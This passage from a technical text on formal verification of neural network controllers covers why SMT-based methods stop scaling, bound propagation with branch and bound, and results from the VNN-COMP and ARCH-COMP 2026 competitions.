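Engineers can also prove the wrong property. The accepted violation of an ACAS Xu property shows that a plausible requirement may not describe what people want. Somebody looked at that result because the solver returned sat. When a requirement is too weak, the solver returns unsat and there is no counterexample to examine.

The file format can also introduce errors. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict types and shared software for reading the files. This helps tools agree on what a file means, but the file could still contain a property that its author did not intend.

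Two quick checks can catch some of these mistakes. The first is to remove the negated property from the query and run it again. The solver should now return sat. If it returns unsat, the assumptions contradict one another, and every property would pass. The second is to replace the controller with one known to violate the property. For the two-neuron loop, an engineer could set u = 0 and check whether the state can leave the range from 0 to 2. The solver should return sat, for example with x = 2 and a next state of 3. If it returns unsat, the query does not test what the engineer intended.

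## Where the method stops scaling

Even a well-built query can require too much computation for the solver to finish. This can happen for several reasons, and the cause matters because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

### Five sources of cost

The most familiar cost is the number of undecided ReLUs, since each one can double the number of cases.

When a tool divides the region of states into boxes, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten intervals per variable, a plant with two state variables needs 100 boxes, and one with 12, such as the quadrotor in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, needs a trillion. Tools can reduce the number by splitting only the variables where it helps. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in the comparison, split four of the quadrotor's variables, which gave 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes, and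 took 58 minutes.

An SMT query needs another copy of the controller and the plant for every step in the time horizon. Most other closed-loop tools avoid the copies by carrying a set of possible states forward one step at a time, but any overestimate of the set at one step also enlarges the set at the next. On a cart-pole problem with 500 control steps, CORA was the only tool to prove the property, and only after its developers had shrunk each of the four variables' starting ranges to 40 percent of its original width, which left 2.6 percent of the original volume.

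Larger regions of starting states leave more neurons undecided and make every bound looser. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor from the full set of starting states. It succeeded in ten seconds after its developers narrowed the range of each of six variables by a factor of 100, so the proof covers one trillionth of the original volume.

A nonlinear plant makes an SMT query nonlinear, but a linear plant can also be hard to verify. In another test problem, one spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds under a speed limit that rises with distance. The equations of motion are linear, yet no tool proved the property. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, a nonlinear constraint. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's set of reachable states grew out of control regardless of the property. The controller's 512 tanh neurons and the large set of starting states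 probably contributed. JuliaReach succeeded after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

These difficulties compound over many control steps, since an SMT query about the quadrotor's 50 steps would contain 50 copies of a controller with 192 sigmoid neurons, or 9,600 neurons in total, and 50 copies of equations with many sines and cosines.

### The reduction from 3-SAT

As the section on Reluplex showed, a single neuron can compute a clause, which is why ReLU verification is NP-complete. The SAT ReLU test networks, which Ladner and colleagues describe, apply this idea to 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying clauses with three literals each. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1 and one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs. One neuron checks each clause, and two more per variable force that input to be 0 or 1. One way to do this is to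 require y ≤ 0, where

y = the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x.

Each term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

ReLU verification is also in NP, because a solver given the right activation pattern can check it in polynomial time with linear arithmetic.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it is a weak guide to how hard a particular controller is to verify. The test formulas had up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and translating them produced networks with up to 700 ReLUs. Four tools settled all 100 networks, with a limit of about 100 seconds per network. But a modern SAT solver would solve the original formulas almost instantly, so the translation makes them much harder in practice.

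### The refuted hypothesis

Until recently, many lower bounds rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It stated that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, even when the number of clauses is only a fixed multiple of that number. Because the reduction needs so few neurons, the hypothesis implied that ReLU verification takes time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case.

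In October 2026, an AI model at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The lower bound for ReLU verification relied on the hypothesis, so it is no longer supported. The problem is still NP-complete, because that result does not depend on the hypothesis. If P equals NP, 3-SAT and ReLU verification both have polynomial-time algorithms, but that question was still open in early December 2026.

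The new 3-SAT algorithms are unlikely to speed up practical solvers soon. They are subexponential, but that term describes only how the running time grows for very large formulas, and the time can still be enormous. For example, an algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would be subexponential but need about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 variables. SAT engines already solve many much larger industrial formulas because clause learning can exploit the structure of those formulas.

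Networks pose a further obstacle because translating a ReLU query into 3-SAT requires variables for the bits of every intermediate number. The racing-drone controller, with 192 neurons, could easily need 300,000 of them. The same hypothetical algorithm would then take about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰ steps, far more than the network's 2¹⁹² activation patterns.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The main alternative to SMT solving computes guaranteed bounds on the output instead of solving the constraints exactly, and it splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. The leading tool of this type is α,β-CROWN. Li and colleagues, who belong to the group that develops it, explain how it works on control problems.

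Suppose the two-neuron loop is in a state x between 0 and 2, and an engineer wants to prove that the state never falls by more than 0.6 in one step. With h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), the fall is

x − x' = −0.5x + h₁ − h₂.

The simplest approach is to bound each term separately. The term −0.5x is at most 0, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0, so the fall is at most 2, a bound that is valid but far too loose.

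Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the terms depend on x. It works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with a linear bound. Because x is never negative, h₁ = x exactly, which leaves 0.5x − h₂. The input of the second neuron, x − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so the neuron is undecided. However, its output is never below the line α(x − 1), for any α from 0 to 1. The fall is therefore at most

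0.5x − α(x − 1).

With α = 0, the bound has a maximum of 1, at x = 2. With α = 1, the maximum is also 1, at x = 0. With α = 0.5, the bound equals 0.5 for every x, which proves the property. The exact maximum is also 0.5, because the state falls by 0.5 from x = 1. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α with the same gradient methods used to train networks.

If the bound were still too loose, the program would branch. Suppose it had kept α = 0 and split the range at x = 1. Below 1, h₂ is zero and the fall is 0.5x. Above 1, h₂ = x − 1 and the fall is 1 − 0.5x. Neither exceeds 0.5, so both halves pass. The program discards every box that passes and splits the others again, often along the input with the largest estimated effect on the bound. It can also split on the state of a neuron, as an SMT solver does. The β in the program's name refers to multipliers that include the condition of such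 a split, for instance x − 1 ≥ 0, in the bound.

Each case takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. The program applies the same matrix multiplications to every box, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. An SMT search is much harder to run this way because the next decision depends on the clause learned from the last conflict, the simplex method changes its equations as it goes, and exact fractions vary in length. Li and colleagues say that SMT and integer programming scale poorly mainly because they make limited use of GPUs and parallelism.

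α,β-CROWN is faster but less precise. It computes with rounded numbers, so the previous section's questions about floating point also apply to its verdicts. It also needs a bounded region, and it can keep splitting forever near a point where the property holds with no margin.

### Barrier functions without an SMT solver

Certificates for continuous plants are a harder test because the query multiplies the slopes of a neural network by the plant's equations. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to control barrier functions. These require only that some permitted action keeps the state in the safe set, whereas the barrier certificates described earlier assume a fixed controller. This makes control barrier functions useful for shields.

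The slope of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer, whose entries depend on the state. Vertovec and colleagues bound the product of two uncertain numbers with linear inequalities called McCormick inequalities. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, for example, then ab is at least a + b − 1 and at most a. Repeating this layer by layer gives linear bounds on the slope. They combine these with linear bounds on the plant to replace the original condition with a stricter linear one. If the stricter condition fails somewhere, the program divides that region further.

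For an SMT solver, the same products turn the query into nonlinear arithmetic, which takes far more computation. Vertovec and colleagues identify the size of the network and the number of state variables as the two bottlenecks, and report that their method verifies larger networks than the best SMT-based techniques. One of them, Alessandro Abate, also helped create Fossil, which relies on Z3 and dReal, so the criticism comes partly from someone who has built a tool on SMT solvers. More time does not always help either. In the LLM2Cert experiments, raising the time limit thirtyfold gained the SMT solvers only one more certificate.

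α,β-CROWN also has an interface that accepts scripts written for dReal. An engineer changes one line of the script and can then run the same query, with the same kind of tolerance, in both tools. This makes fair comparisons easy, but Li and colleagues' claim that their tool scales much better than dReal comes without running times for the two.

### VNN-COMP 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the yearly neural network verification competition. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, while Vibecheck had 2,279, PyRAT 1,814 and NeuralSAT 1,726. No team entered Z3, dReal or Marabou as its verifier, so the results do not measure how far these solvers lag behind. Only SobolBox used Z3, and only to read input ranges and compare estimated output ranges with the property.

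NeuralSAT shows how the architecture of an SMT solver performs when its theory solver uses bounds instead of simplex alone. It came second of seven tools in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues. It came fourth in 2026, partly because penalties for errors reduced its score to zero on two problem sets. Without those penalties, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT. Its search could therefore compete with the leading tools on many problems, but its errors are a serious defect in a verifier.

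The table gives the number of queries that the winner and NeuralSAT settled in six of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov functions for a drone | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Neural safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Aircraft taxiing with a camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 63 |
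| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 137 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

NeuralSAT and PyRAT each settled 15 of the 18 queries about VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. Of the 80 queries about the smallest network in the table, PyRAT settled eight and NeuralSAT none. The difference comes from the properties being checked. A query about VGG-16 concerns small changes to a single picture, sometimes to a single pixel. A Lyapunov query covers a whole ring of states around the target, and the function has to decrease everywhere in it. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the Lyapunov queries. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this set, and the limit was only about 27 seconds per query, so other tools might do better with more time. Even so, the number of parameters seems to be a poor guide to how hard a controller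 is to verify.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

The comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, part of the yearly ARCH-COMP event, covers complete closed loops. Four tools attempted 12 problems. All four compute sets that contain every state the loop can reach, and none is an SMT solver. The controllers had fewer than 1,000 neurons, at most five hidden layers and at most 12 inputs.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
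|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Simple car | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | not proved | not proved | not proved |

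The fourth tool, immrax, is very fast on some problems, taking 0.12 seconds on cruise control. But it models the controller as reacting continuously rather than at fixed intervals, which can change the verdict. For example, a single-pendulum controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds but violates it when it reacts continuously.

Progress on verifying closed loops has been slow recently. Tools reached essentially the same verdicts on the same problems in 2025 and 2026. The main change was speed. For example, JuliaReach cut the time for one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

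### Cars, walking robots and language models

These sizes are small compared with those of many systems people would like to verify. A car that steers from camera images may receive frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in three colours, or about 6.2 million numbers per frame. In the taxiing problem, researchers avoid such large inputs by placing a second network in front of the controller. This network generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. Nine of the 13 competition tools settled all 60 queries. As with the distorted images in the previous section, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

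The competition included one set of problems with 1.2 million inputs, from Collins Aerospace. All six queries had counterexamples, so the set shows that tools can find failures at that scale but not whether they can prove that a property holds.

For a walking robot, the number of state variables is a problem even if the controller is small. A common four-legged design has three motors per leg, so its state includes 12 joint angles, 12 joint speeds, and 12 numbers for the position, orientation and motion of its body. That is 36 variables, three times as many as the quadrotor has, and splitting each range only once would produce 69 billion boxes. The equations also change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, and four feet allow 16 combinations of contact.

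Language models are even harder to verify. The vision transformers in the competition share their basic architecture but have fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 transformer queries. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence. The proposers had removed nearly all queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed.

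One competition set concerns language, but it verifies only a small classifier that reads a language model's output, not the language model itself. The language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The classifier has 128 hidden neurons, and two tools settled all 1,080 queries about it. Each query covers a box around 30-number summaries of a sentence and its generated rewordings, but a person might phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

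### Training networks that are easier to verify

The controller is often the easiest part of the system to change. The two navigation controllers in the table have the same architecture, with two layers of 64 ReLUs, but the robust one was trained by passing sets of nearby states through the network and adjusting the weights for each set as a whole. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for the robust one instead of 640, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. CORA may have benefited most because its developers also work on this training method, which uses the same type of set as CORA's analysis, but the other tools' results suggest that they benefit too.

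Li and colleagues describe a more direct version, called certified training. α,β-CROWN computes a guaranteed lower bound on how well a property holds in each box, and the training program adjusts the network to raise this bound above zero. The program also splits boxes where training makes no progress. For a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Certified training cannot weaken the final proof, since the verifier still has to check the finished network.

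Certified training can make networks robust, but their performance may suffer. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the networks trained for the larger pixel changes classified only about 57 percent of images correctly and could be proved robust on about 35 percent. Even with this training, α,β-CROWN exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, and on 14 percent of those for one of the wider networks. Controllers usually have far fewer inputs than image classifiers, so these figures do not predict how much performance a controller would lose.

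### Abstraction and decomposition

An alternative to retraining the controller is to prove that its output stays close to a simpler formula, then use that formula in the rest of the proof. For this purpose, each taxiing query checks whether the network's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula over a small region.

For the plant x' = 1.5x + u, suppose a network verifier proves that a large controller's action stays within 0.05 of −0.6x while x is between −1 and 1. The next state is then within 0.05 of 0.9x, so it lies between −0.95 and 0.95. If the state starts between −1 and 1, it therefore stays there for all time, which proves the loop safe. This last step is a query in linear arithmetic that includes no neurons.

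If the margin is too wide, the simple version may violate a property that the real controller satisfies. A complicated controller may also need a separate formula for each of many regions. The margin must also be proved. In the competition's Lyapunov problems, a small ReLU network approximates the drone's equations of motion. Without a bound on the difference between the two, the proofs apply only to the network, not to the drone.

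VerSAILLE, described earlier, instead splits the verification into one proof about the plant and one query about the network. The network query no longer depends on the time horizon, but it still depends on the number of state variables, and someone has to find a suitable control envelope.

### SMT as one component

SMT solvers can still handle the parts of a proof where exact arithmetic or logical choices matter most. Teuber and colleagues' tool Mosaic already does this by applying linear bounds first and then using an SMT solver on the regions the bounds leave undecided.

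An aircraft problem in ARCH-COMP suggests another use for SMT solvers. A collision-avoidance system issues an advisory every second for ten seconds, and after most advisories the pilot may choose among three accelerations, which allows up to 59,049 sequences of choices. The tools fixed a rule for the pilot, such as always taking the middle acceleration, rather than checking every sequence. For one of the initial climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe under the middle-acceleration rule. From the same climb rate, both found a violation when the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer to the intruder.

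An SMT query could encode each of the pilot's choices as an "or", and one learned clause could rule out many sequences at once. Each of the nine networks has 100 ReLUs, so ten steps would still involve 1,000 ReLUs, probably too many for a general solver. A more promising design would use bound propagation to settle most of the ReLUs and leave the pilot's choices to the SAT engine.
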